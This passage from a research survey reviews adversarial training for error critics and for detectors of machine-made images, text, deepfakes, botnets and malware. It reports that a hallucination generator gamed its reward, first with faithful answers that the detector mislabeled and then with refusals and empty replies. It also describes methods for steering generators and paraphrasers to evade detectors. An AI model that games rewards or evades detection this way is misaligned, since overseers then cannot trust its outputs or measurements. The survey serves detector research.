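The first round of self-play made the critic report more errors on the PRM800K test set and fewer on DeltaBench, among both wrong and correct steps. The critic had trained only on short solutions, so the longer reasoning in DeltaBench may have changed how it judged a step. A threshold chosen on one kind of reasoning could therefore work badly on another.

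Chen and colleagues also used the critic while a solver worked, and had the solver retry each step the critic rejected. This raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 78.0% to 83.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A critic can be useful here despite many false alarms, because retrying a correct step often does little harm. But they didn't repeat the test with the round 0 critic, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from self-play.

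### Other learned adversaries

Juneja and colleagues train the generator and critic together throughout. The generator receives a reward of +1 for a wrong step that the critic accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the critic catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. An automatic check compares each altered step with the reference solution, using calculations and rules rather than another language model. Half of the critic's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier generators so that the critic can still detect old errors.

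On part of PRM800K, this critic had higher precision and recall than the alternatives tested. Most of the other evidence is indirect, because it measures how many problems solvers get right with the critic's help. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the best previous trained critic, but the individual scores in its table give an average gain of only 2.3.

The critic often missed theorems applied where they didn't hold. In one case, a solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose signs did not alternate from term to term, and the critic accepted it. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator had trouble planting this kind of error. CriticGPT had a similar weakness with errors that its human adversaries rarely planted. Replacing people with a model makes planted errors cheaper but doesn't ensure that they include the kinds that matter. None of these experiments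 compares human and learned adversaries on the same critic.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hallucinations, here meaning statements that a source document contradicts or doesn't support. The generator answers a question about a document and tries to include a hallucination that the detector will miss. The detector makes ten attempts at each answer. The generator's reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. The expected reward is highest for hallucinations that the detector finds about 23% of the time.

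The generator soon learned to earn this reward without writing hallucinations. It gave faithful answers that were wrongly labeled as hallucinations, and earned a high reward when the detector correctly didn't report them. Yang and colleagues therefore required that the answer either leave out the known correct answer or name something found in neither the question nor the document. The generator then produced refusals and empty replies, which also leave out the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for those.

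Yang and colleagues tested the detector on RAGTruth, among other collections. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes RAGTruth's question-answering part as natural hallucinations from six language models, labelled by people. It contrasts these with HaluEval, for which a model wrote wrong answers on request. Yang and colleagues report that self-play progressively improved small detectors until they matched or outperformed advanced language models. This is encouraging evidence about natural errors, but they had first trained the detector on human-labelled examples from RAGTruth itself, so the planted hallucinations added to natural training data rather than replacing it.

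A good result on planted errors alone is much weaker evidence that a critic can catch models' own errors. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, Huang, Du and Snoek (2026) train one model to alter image captions, judge whether they match the picture, and repair them. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 83.2% to 86.9%, with the largest gain on a benchmark of attributes and relations, two of the things the model had learned to alter. People or programs constructed most of the mismatches in these benchmarks, so the gain may not extend to captioning models' own mistakes.

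### When a model checks its own work

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted and natural errors more directly. They trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and correct errors in their own working on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. Fixed rules, rather than a learned adversary, planted the errors. They then cut off the working just after an error and checked whether the model recognised the error. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct working.

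The models usually recognised far fewer natural errors than planted ones. Recognition dropped from 94% to 8% for a Qwen model on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for a Gemma model on multiplication. On multiplication, the Qwen model recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

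This happened even though the planting rules could produce almost all the natural errors. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty solutions from each model and, for each solution, drew 10,000 planted errors at the point where the natural error occurred. The draws included the exact natural error for 95% to 99% of the solutions. But the Gemma model missed 17% of planted errors and 80% of its own. By the earlier frequency bound, some errors must therefore have been at least 4.7 times as common among its own errors as among the planted ones.

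A likely explanation is that the rules planted errors at random steps, including many that the model could do correctly. If the model checks a step by redoing it, it will catch planted errors at those steps but often repeat its own errors. A separate critic has a better chance of catching the model's own errors, because its weaknesses may differ from those of the model that wrote the answer. The risk of missing them probably increases when the critic, the generator and the model under review all come from the same family.

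Where correctness is easy to test, developers can avoid planted errors. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a code critic on a fixed model's own attempts and rewards it for how well that model corrects its code after reading the critique. This needs no human labels, and the critic learns from the kind of errors it will see in use. But the reward measures the corrected code, not the accuracy of the critique, so a false alarm does not lower the reward if the model writing the code ignores it.

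## Detectors of machine-made images and text

A detector of machine-made content decides whether a model or a person produced an image or text. Labelled examples are easy to get, since anyone can run an image generator and label every result correctly, but it is harder to get enough variety. In use, the detector will receive pictures from generators that its developers never had, pictures that a website has shrunk and compressed, and real photographs that somebody has altered in one small area. These are the natural cases, and a test on new output from the training generator covers none of them.

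BugLab's selector could plant harmless edits and label them as bugs. Image detection mostly avoids this problem because every picture from an image generator is machine-made, however hard it is to recognise, so searching for pictures the detector misses doesn't produce wrong labels. But the detector now has the same job as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, and a generator that fooled it perfectly would leave it nothing to learn.

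The detectors in this section flag machine-made items instead of faults, so a false positive is human work flagged as machine-made. Many papers report only balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of human work accepted as genuine. Random guessing and calling everything genuine both score 50%.

### Steering an image generator towards the detector's mistakes

In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) start with a detector that recognises pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, then adjust the generator until the detector classifies its pictures as photographs. Their system, PROBE, has much the same objective as learned bug selection, but with images, gradients can pass from the detector back into the generator.

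PROBE freezes the generator's original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. For a given prompt and starting noise, let $x$ be the original generator's picture and $x'$ the adjusted generator's. The extra parameters minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\big(1 - p(\text{fake} \mid x')\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \gamma(x') - \gamma(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

The first term falls as the detector rates $x'$ more likely to be a photograph. The second term keeps the picture realistic by penalising differences between $x'$ and $x$ in $\gamma$, the features that a fixed image-recognition network computes. Cao and colleagues describe this as exploring the detector's decision boundary, although the first term also rewards pictures well past the boundary, which the detector classifies as photographs with high confidence.

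The generator works through 20,000 captions once, and PROBE saves the pictures it makes along the way, so the set probably ranges from nearly ordinary pictures to much harder ones. The researchers then train the detector further, giving half the weight to its original data and half to the saved pictures together with an equal number of photographs with matching captions.

With ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, average balanced accuracy over seven test collections rose from 63.5% to 78.1%. Repeating the procedure against the improved detector added 1.3 points, and a third round added 0.7. These small gains may be due more to the number of pictures than to adapting them to the detector, since doubling the number of first-round pictures gave 78.9%, half a point less than the second round.

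Less than half of the first-round gain came from simply having more pictures. On five of the collections, 20,000 ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same captions raised the average by 4.6 points, pictures with adversarial changes to their pixels raised it by 7.7, and PROBE's pictures raised it by 13.1.

Drift towards unrealistic pictures harmed the detector less than one might expect. When Cao and colleagues removed the realism term, an automatic score of picture quality fell from 4.37 to 0.01, but the detector still reached 74.7% on the seven collections.

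PROBE helped little with some unseen generators. ResNet-50 still did about as well as guessing on DALL·E 2, Adobe's Firefly and BigGAN, an older generator with a different design (50.0% before and 49.4% after). On DALL·E 3, however, its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 90.2%. Cao and colleagues found that BigGAN's pictures formed a separate cluster in the detector's internal features, with little overlap with PROBE's. An adversary built on one generator can expose only the weaknesses that generator can trigger. The problem was smaller with DINOv2, a stronger starting network that had already learned from a very large number of images. Its accuracy on BigGAN rose from 80.2% to 95.0%, and its overall average from 87.4% to 93.9%.

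These scores may be somewhat too high. The paper's appendix describes measuring balanced accuracy "on all datasets" after each pass through the training data and using early stopping. If that includes the test collections, their generators weren't entirely unseen. The comparisons between training methods are probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

### Changing only the starting noise

Stable Diffusion begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, leave the generator $G$ and the prompt $c$ alone and adjust only the starting noise $z$, to minimise

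$$-\ln\big(1 - p(\text{fake} \mid G(z, c))\big).$$

The search stops when the detector's probability of "fake" falls below 50%, or after 100 steps. It collected six successes for each of 1,000 prompts. The method doesn't train a generator, so each picture needs a new search. The unmodified generator could have produced every one of these pictures, so the search needs no separate realism term.

Many searches succeeded within about ten steps. Zhou and colleagues conclude that detectors rely on traces of the starting noise, a tendency they call latent prior bias. That conclusion may be too specific, because the noise also determines the pose, lighting and background when the prompt is fixed. They note that successful pictures typically differ in such ways. The attack shows that the detector depends on something the noise affects, which could be almost anything in the picture.

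Adding the 6,000 pictures to the training data helped the detectors with pictures from unseen generators. The next table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 and for a detector based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Both had trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Source of test pictures | CLIP, before | CLIP, after | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
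| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| Midjourney | 82.1% | 90.4% | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| GLIDE | 78.9% | 97.4% | 52.8% | 75.3% |
| ADM | 53.8% | 83.8% | 50.0% | 58.1% |
| BigGAN | 57.5% | 97.3% | 49.6% | 62.8% |
| Average of eight generators | 79.2% | 94.6% | 70.2% | 74.1% |

ResNet-50 made gains but lost 15 points on the generator it was first trained on. The CLIP detector had no such loss, but its second training phase also added trainable parameters throughout the network, whereas the first had trained only the last layer on the task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the average rose by 4.9 points instead of 15.4. The extra parameters can't explain the whole gain, though, because the same network trained on images with altered pixels reached only 82–83%.

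The result on Chameleon, a collection of realistic pictures from online art communities, is much weaker. The detector's overall accuracy of 66.1% was the best among those compared, but it caught only 33.9% of the machine-made pictures and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the real ones. AIDE, the runner-up, caught 20.3% of the fakes and flagged 5.6% of the real pictures, so part of the improvement came with more false alarms. The detector's balanced accuracy works out at 62.1%, below the 74.0% that Cao and colleagues report for ResNet-50 with PROBE on the same collection.

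The same CLIP detector scored 96.8% on GenImage++, a test set Zhou and colleagues made with newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. That set contains only machine-made pictures, so the score is recall, and a detector that called everything fake would get 100%. Even as recall, it is nearly three times the figure for Chameleon. Pictures that researchers produce in bulk from prompts seem far easier to detect than ones people have chosen to post.

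Retraining also made the CLIP detector more resistant to attack. A repeat of the noise search fooled the original detector for 75 of 100 prompts and the retrained one for 25. Resisting attack and catching ordinary fakes are separate abilities, though both improved here.

### Pictures in circulation

Chameleon and similar collections take many of their images from people who openly share generated art. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead followed news events and fact-checks in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They gathered 600 generated or edited images, most of which had circulated as evidence for some claim, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked each label against evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph.

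All ten detectors built specifically for images did worse here than on eight earlier test collections. The next table shows five of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model that can read images. The last column is calculated from the recall and false-positive rate, assuming one image in a hundred is machine-made.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, earlier collections | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% |
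|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 12% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% | 5% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% | 10% |
| DDA | 85.1% | 64.6% | 37.7% | 8.5% | 4% |
| CO-SPY | 71.1% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not given | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% | 28% |

Cao and colleagues use four collections as in-the-wild tests of PROBE, including three of the earlier ones. OmniAID scored between 93% and 99% on those three, but 62.5% on WildAIGC-Bench. PROBE's best detector has similar scores on two of the three and a lower score on Chameleon, so we can't infer from those results how well it would handle images like those in WildAIGC-Bench. Yu and colleagues tested neither PROBE nor the noise-search method.

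B-Free and DDA had the highest balanced accuracy of the ten detectors. Both were trained on real photographs paired with Stable Diffusion reconstructions of them, so the real and fake examples showed the same things. This method produces hard fakes without any feedback from the detector, much as SemSeed produced useful bugs by imitating real ones.

The detectors did worst on small edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and for 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems they tested accepted both versions as genuine. In one case, from a dispute over fire safety, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted it as proof that the hazard was gone. None of the systems told the two versions apart. Nearly all of such a picture is a genuine photograph, so it may contain little that a detector trained on wholly generated pictures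 can recognise.

General-purpose models did better partly because they could use knowledge of the world. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. The general-purpose models also used captions and watermarks. Cropping the surrounding material out of 126 images lowered these models' recall by an average of 12.8 points but raised the specialised detectors' recall by 5.0. Some of the models may also have been trained on the images or on news stories about them.

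Detectors also become outdated. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 machine-made images from X posts to which users had attached corrections, and on an equal number of real images that had circulated with misleading captions. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recall fell from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE, another specialised detector, and from 82.2% to 62.2% for the general-purpose model Gemma 3. False-positive rates hardly changed, which fits the researchers' explanation that newer generators leave fewer traces.

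Those false-positive rates were all high, from 15% for GPT-5-mini to 31% for Gemma 3. B-Free wrongly flagged 27.8% of the real images, nine times its rate on WildAIGC-Bench. Labelling errors could explain part of this 25-point gap, since a hand check agreed with only 92% of the labels on miscaptioned images, but not all of it. Many of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench come from credited photographers and archives, whereas copies on X have presumably been compressed and re-posted more often. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of photograph may therefore be badly wrong for another.

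Ordinary image processing can also defeat detectors. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 156 processing tools from public sources without using feedback from detectors. The most effective tool against each of six detectors made between 25% and 100% of the tested fakes pass as real, depending on the detector.

There is less evidence about video. Chrysidis and colleagues collected more than 86,000 posts with misleading videos but tested detectors only on still images. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake detectors, cites an earlier field test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, in which commercial products were markedly less accurate on recently circulated material than their vendors claimed.

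### Deepfakes from a different collection

Deepfakes are pictures or videos in which software has replaced or altered a face. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, examined whether adversarial training protects deepfake detectors when the test images come from a different collection than the training images. They trained five detector designs on FaceForensics++, which contains four kinds of face manipulation, and tested them on that collection and on Celeb-DF, which uses a fifth. They produced the adversarial examples with a gradient search, not a learned generator.

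The study used three attacks. FGSM is a one-step gradient search, PGD takes several steps, and FPBA also changes the image's frequency patterns. A fifth of the training images were attacked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the three attacks and five detector designs. "Same design" means the attacker prepared the attack on the same type of detector as the one under test.

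| Attacks used in training | Same collection, same design | Same collection, other design | Other collection, same design | Other collection, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, prepared on all designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

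Within one collection, adversarial training worked very well. On the other collection it often made the detectors easier to fool. Training on all three attacks cut the success rate from 85.7% to 1.1% in the easiest case for the defender, but raised it from 53.0% to 59.1% when only the collection changed. FPBA was the only single attack that helped on both measures across collections, and it helped by just a few points. (The paper also gives "mitigation rates", some of which look more favourable. For detectors trained on a single attack, these compare success averaged over three attacks with the original success rate of only one.)

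Some of the failures on Celeb-DF probably weren't caused by the attack, because the success rate counts every attacked image the detector misclassifies, including any it would have misclassified anyway.

On unattacked images from FaceForensics++, the area under the ROC curve was 95.4% before adversarial training and between 94.3% and 95.5% after it. On the unfamiliar Celeb-DF collection, it rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. Adversarial training thus made the detectors slightly better at recognising ordinary deepfakes in Celeb-DF but often left them more open to attack there, a difference that a single robustness score would not show.

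### Paraphrasers against text detectors

Text brings back the problem of discrete choices. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, handled it with reinforcement learning. They had a language model continue the openings of human-written documents, then trained a second model, the paraphraser, to rewrite the continuations so that the detector would take them for human writing. If $D(x)$ is the detector's probability that a text is human, the paraphraser's reward is $D$ of its own output. The detector minimises

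$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln D(x_h)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1 - D(x_m))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1 - D(x_p))\big],$$

where $x_h$ is a human text, $x_m$ the model's continuation and $x_p$ the paraphrase. The weight $\lambda$ compensates for having two machine-made texts for every human one.

On unaltered machine text, RADAR was about as good as the best existing detectors. Its advantage was in resisting evasion by paraphrasing, and that advantage held for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a paraphraser not used in training. On text that GPT-3.5-Turbo had paraphrased, RADAR's area under the ROC curve was 31.6% higher than that of the best alternative.

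*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GREATER, a system whose adversary changes individual words instead of rewriting whole passages. The adversary uses an openly available model to estimate which words most affect the detector's output, and replaces them one at a time until that output changes. It then restores any word that did not need replacing. The adversary and the detector both update in every training step. Across 16 kinds of alteration and attack, the average success rate against the resulting detector was 5.5%, only 0.67 points lower than against the best existing defence.

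Neither result establishes that adversarial training helps with ordinary text. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, provide better evidence because they compare several methods on unattacked text, using the same underlying classifier, RoBERTa, and very few labelled examples. In their method, REACT, a language model rewrites each training text to sound more human. Its prompt includes the most human-sounding and most machine-sounding texts collected so far, according to a stand-in for the detector. The adversary adapts because the stand-in learns from the detector's outputs and the collection of rewrites keeps growing, while the language model itself is not trained.

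On the DetectRL collection, REACT's accuracy with 32 labelled examples was 99.5%, compared with 86.1% for plain RoBERTa. With 64 examples, REACT's lead almost disappeared (99.8% compared with 99.4%). With 128, the lead was about four points, and plain RoBERTa's results varied a lot between random selections of examples. Averages over all four collections, calculated from the paper's results, show the trend more clearly.

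| Labelled examples | Plain RoBERTa | RADAR | GREATER | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| 128 | 90.2% | 85.5% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| 256 | 94.9% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 96.4% |

As the number of training examples grows, REACT's lead over plain RoBERTa shrinks from 8.6 points to 1.4, while GREATER goes from 10.6 points worse than plain RoBERTa to 1.1 points better. Attacking a detector that has barely learned the task may confuse it, and Duan and colleagues add a second loss term partly to keep training stable. The comparison puts RADAR at a disadvantage, since it was originally trained on 160,000 documents. It may also slightly favor REACT, because the rewrites give it many more machine-written texts than plain RoBERTa gets, and with 32 examples almost any additional text could help.

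Duan and colleagues report resistance to attack separately. Attacks using four kinds of rewriting succeeded against REACT 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 points less often than against the best alternative in each setting. The advantage was still 2.2 points with 256 examples, so with plenty of data, the reason to use adversarial training is more to resist deliberate evasion than to detect ordinary machine text.

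All four collections are benchmarks, and RADAR's test texts were continuations that a model wrote for the test. None of these results comes from text that somebody had passed off as their own, so none is comparable to WildAIGC-Bench.

### False accusations

A person may be accused of cheating when a text detector mistakes their writing for a machine's. Hu and colleagues cite OpenAI's own evaluation of the classifier it released in January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if a university ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, it would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, so about three in four flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors do much worse on texts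 by non-native English speakers.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk that a detector will mistake human writing for machine text. With 256 examples, REACT was right 92.4% of the time on RAID, the hardest of its four collections. If its error rate were the same for human and machine text, it would still wrongly flag about one in 13 human-written texts.

The adversaries in these systems are mostly used to find misses, meaning machine-made content that the detector fails to flag. GREATER's adversary edits only machine text, on the assumption that nobody has a reason to make human writing look machine-made. REACT also rewrites human texts during training, but labels them as machine-written. This labeling is reasonable if the aim is to catch any use of a language model, but a student flagged for using a chatbot to tidy up grammar might consider the accusation false.

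It would be difficult to build an adversary that instead looks for human writing that the detector wrongly flags as machine-made. The generator of security flaws in *Peer Pressure* can write a harmless change that looks dangerous, and an automatic check can confirm that the change is harmless. But a language model can't produce hard examples of human writing, because whatever it writes is machine-made. Those examples have to come from people, which leaves developers with hard-example mining, the older method of retraining a detector on its own false alarms.

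## Object recognition, malware and harmful requests

Hard-example mining can't supply a picture that nobody has taken, such as one of a car mostly hidden behind an air conditioner. By 2017, object recognition researchers were training generators to fill such gaps, and others have since tried a similar approach with malware and harmful messages to chatbots.

### Hiding parts of an object

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained one against an adversary that hides parts of the objects. The detector first turns each candidate region into a small grid of features (6 by 6 cells in one of their networks). The adversary sets some of these cells to zero, leaving the photograph and the label unchanged.

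The adversary learns by imitation, much like BugLab's selector. The researchers first slide a window a ninth the size of the grid across it and train the adversary to predict which position raises the loss most. They then train the two networks together, and the adversary imitates the masks it made that most lowered the object detector's score. One of the two images in each batch stays unaltered.

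The next table compares ways of choosing what to hide. The score is mean average precision, which averages precision over levels of recall and then over 20 kinds of object.

| Training method | Score on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 57.0% |
| Cells hidden at random | 57.3% |
| Worst window, found by trying them all | 57.7% |
| Adversary trained once, then frozen | 57.5% |
| Adversary that keeps learning | 58.5% |

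The random control was fair because it hid the same number of cells. Learning what to hide improved the score by 1.2 points more than hiding cells at random, but only if the adversary kept adapting. The learned adversary also did better than the exhaustive search, probably because the search tried only square windows and the adversary could hide other combinations of cells. Each figure is a single result, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

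A second adversary rotated groups of features. Wang and colleagues had to limit the rotation to 10 degrees, because the adversary could otherwise have turned objects upside down, which makes most of them very hard to recognise. This hand-set limit is a simple protection against drift. With both adversaries and a larger network, the score rose from 69.1% to 71.4%.

Hard-example mining did about as well as the adversarial method, which scored higher on VOC 2007 (71.4% against 69.9%) and lower on VOC 2012 (69.0% against 69.8%). Combining a detector trained with each method gave 71.7% on VOC 2012, better than combining two trained with the same method, so the methods seem to correct somewhat different weaknesses.

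The test images were ordinary photographs, so these are gains on natural cases. But the photographs came from the same collections as the training images, and the researchers didn't report separate scores for partly hidden objects, which the adversary was meant to help detect. False alarms lower mean average precision, but the paper doesn't give a false-positive rate. It does show some new mistakes, such as a wheelchair detected as a bicycle after the adversary had often hidden the wheels of bicycles in training.

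### Learned noise against tuned random noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested a learned generator against much stronger alternatives. Their generator is a small network that turns random numbers into noise, which they add to a photograph to confuse an image classifier. It draws the noise for each pixel independently from one distribution, so it can't target particular parts of the picture. It can only learn what kind of noise confuses the classifier most, and a fixed limit on the noise's total strength prevents it from adding more.

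The researchers train the classifier and generator in turn. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions so that the classifier doesn't lose its resistance to them. At regular intervals, the researchers replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch, in case the old one has converged on a poor strategy.

They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of simulated corruption, such as blur, fog, snow and compression. Three of the 15 are types of noise, which could favor classifiers trained on noise, so the last column excludes them. AugMix, one of the comparison methods, combines ordinary image edits and has no adversary.

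| Training | All corruptions | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, no earlier versions | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |

On corruptions other than noise, learned noise improved accuracy by 5.4 points over ordinary training, and random noise improved it by 4.8. Several earlier studies had found that random noise helped little or not at all with these corruptions. Rusak and colleagues got a better result mainly by tuning the strength of the random noise, partly on ImageNet-C itself. If they had compared the learned generator with poorly tuned random noise, they could easily have credited the generator with most of the gain. Without replay of earlier noise, the generator did slightly worse than random noise.

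A test against noise alone would have made the advantage of adversarial training over random noise look much larger. The researchers trained new noise generators to attack each finished classifier, and measured how strong the noise had to be to change the classifier's answer. Compared with ordinary training, training on random noise doubled the required strength, and adversarial training raised it sixfold. On the other corruptions, adversarial training was only 0.6 points better than training on random noise.

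A program had added the corruptions, such as fog and snow, to clear photographs, so none of them was natural. The classifier always chose one of 1,000 kinds of object, so it had no false-positive rate in the usual sense. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed (76.0% against 76.1%).

### Whether artificial tests predict natural ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether models that withstand artificial changes to images also do better on unmodified photographs from a new source. They tested 204 image classifiers, 86 of which were trained or designed to be robust.

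A classifier can do better on new photographs just because it is better at recognising objects in general. Suppose one model scores 80% on the usual test and 75% on the new one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points on the new photographs and the first loses only 5. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

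$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{usual}}),$$

where $\beta$ gives the new-test accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same score on the usual test. They estimated $\beta$ from 78 models without any special robustness training. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test with new photographs, these models fell almost exactly on one curve.

Robustness to artificial image changes predicted very little about robustness on new photographs. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to gradient-based attacks. Robustness to some individual changes, such as altered brightness, predicted natural results better than the averages did, but training on those changes did not make models much more robust on new photographs.

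For video, the researchers took sets of neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On one collection, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy so much that, for one common type of network, accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 points lower than without it. A model can therefore lose less accuracy under difficult conditions than another model and still be less accurate under them.

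ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, is a clearer exception. On this dataset, one adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Training on artificially hard examples can therefore help with some natural changes, even though performance on such examples is a poor guide to natural robustness overall.

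Difficulty can also be specific to one model. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Among better models, each extra point on the usual test came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. If developers test a new fault detector on the cases that the old one missed, they may similarly overestimate the improvement.

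Training on much larger and more varied collections was the only change that helped on several natural tests, and it did not always help. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Current vision models learn from far more data, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what such models can do. Evaluations still need to account for ordinary accuracy. Doing so makes BugLab's result look somewhat better, because learned selection helped with real bugs while accuracy on random bugs barely changed.

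### Realistic and unrealistic attacks

In security, an altered input has to keep working. Changing a few bytes of a program may stop it from running, whereas changing a pixel in a picture always produces another picture. Many attack methods alter only the features, the list of numbers that the detector receives, even if no real file could have those features. These methods are much faster. In one comparison, a realistic malware example took 45 seconds to make and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

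In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take little computation to generate, protects models against realistic ones. They studied text classifiers, detectors of botnet traffic (the network activity of hijacked computers) and a Windows malware detector. For text, the unrealistic method misspelled words and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. The table shows how often each model correctly classified inputs altered by realistic attacks.

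| Task | No attacks in training | Unrealistic attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

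Training on unrealistic examples worked perfectly for botnets, helped a little with text and didn't help with malware. Making four times as many of these examples didn't improve the results for text or malware. One of the three methods for generating unrealistic malware examples followed known rules about which features can occur together, but training on its examples didn't help either.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an input through the model's feature space. For botnets, both attacks moved inputs in similar directions and relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. For malware, the directions were much less alike, and the realistic attacks made far larger changes.

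But direction and size can't be the whole explanation. On both measures, the two attacks on film reviews were at least as similar as the two on Neris traffic, yet unrealistic training protected the botnet detector much better. The researchers also found that synonym swaps reached a wider range of points than misspellings, which probably matters more than direction or size. Making more misspellings doesn't produce a synonym, so this is another case of the coverage problem.

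Part of the advantage of realistic training in the table may come from familiarity, because the model trained on realistic attacks was tested on the same attack. The researchers separated realism from familiarity only for text, by testing a second method of swapping synonyms. On offensive tweets, accuracy against this second method was 18.5% without adversarial training, 28.0% after training on misspellings and 45.0% after training on the first synonym method. Realism, or at least training on synonym swaps in general, therefore helped against an unfamiliar attack. The malware result doesn't show whether realistic training would also help against unfamiliar malware attacks.

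Algorithms also made all the attacks in this study, even the "realistic" ones, so none were natural examples from criminals. The study had no control with random changes and didn't report false-positive rates. The missing rates matter most for botnets, because the 100% scores measure only recall on attacked traffic. On Rbot, the hardened detector's area under the ROC curve was only 63.5%, not far above chance. The malware result is more reassuring, since ordinary accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.2%.

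### Generated attacks on a processor

Attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown steal data through work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. The processor's built-in counters record events such as cache misses, so a detector can look for unusual patterns in them. In *EVAX*, Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) trained such a detector using generated attacks.

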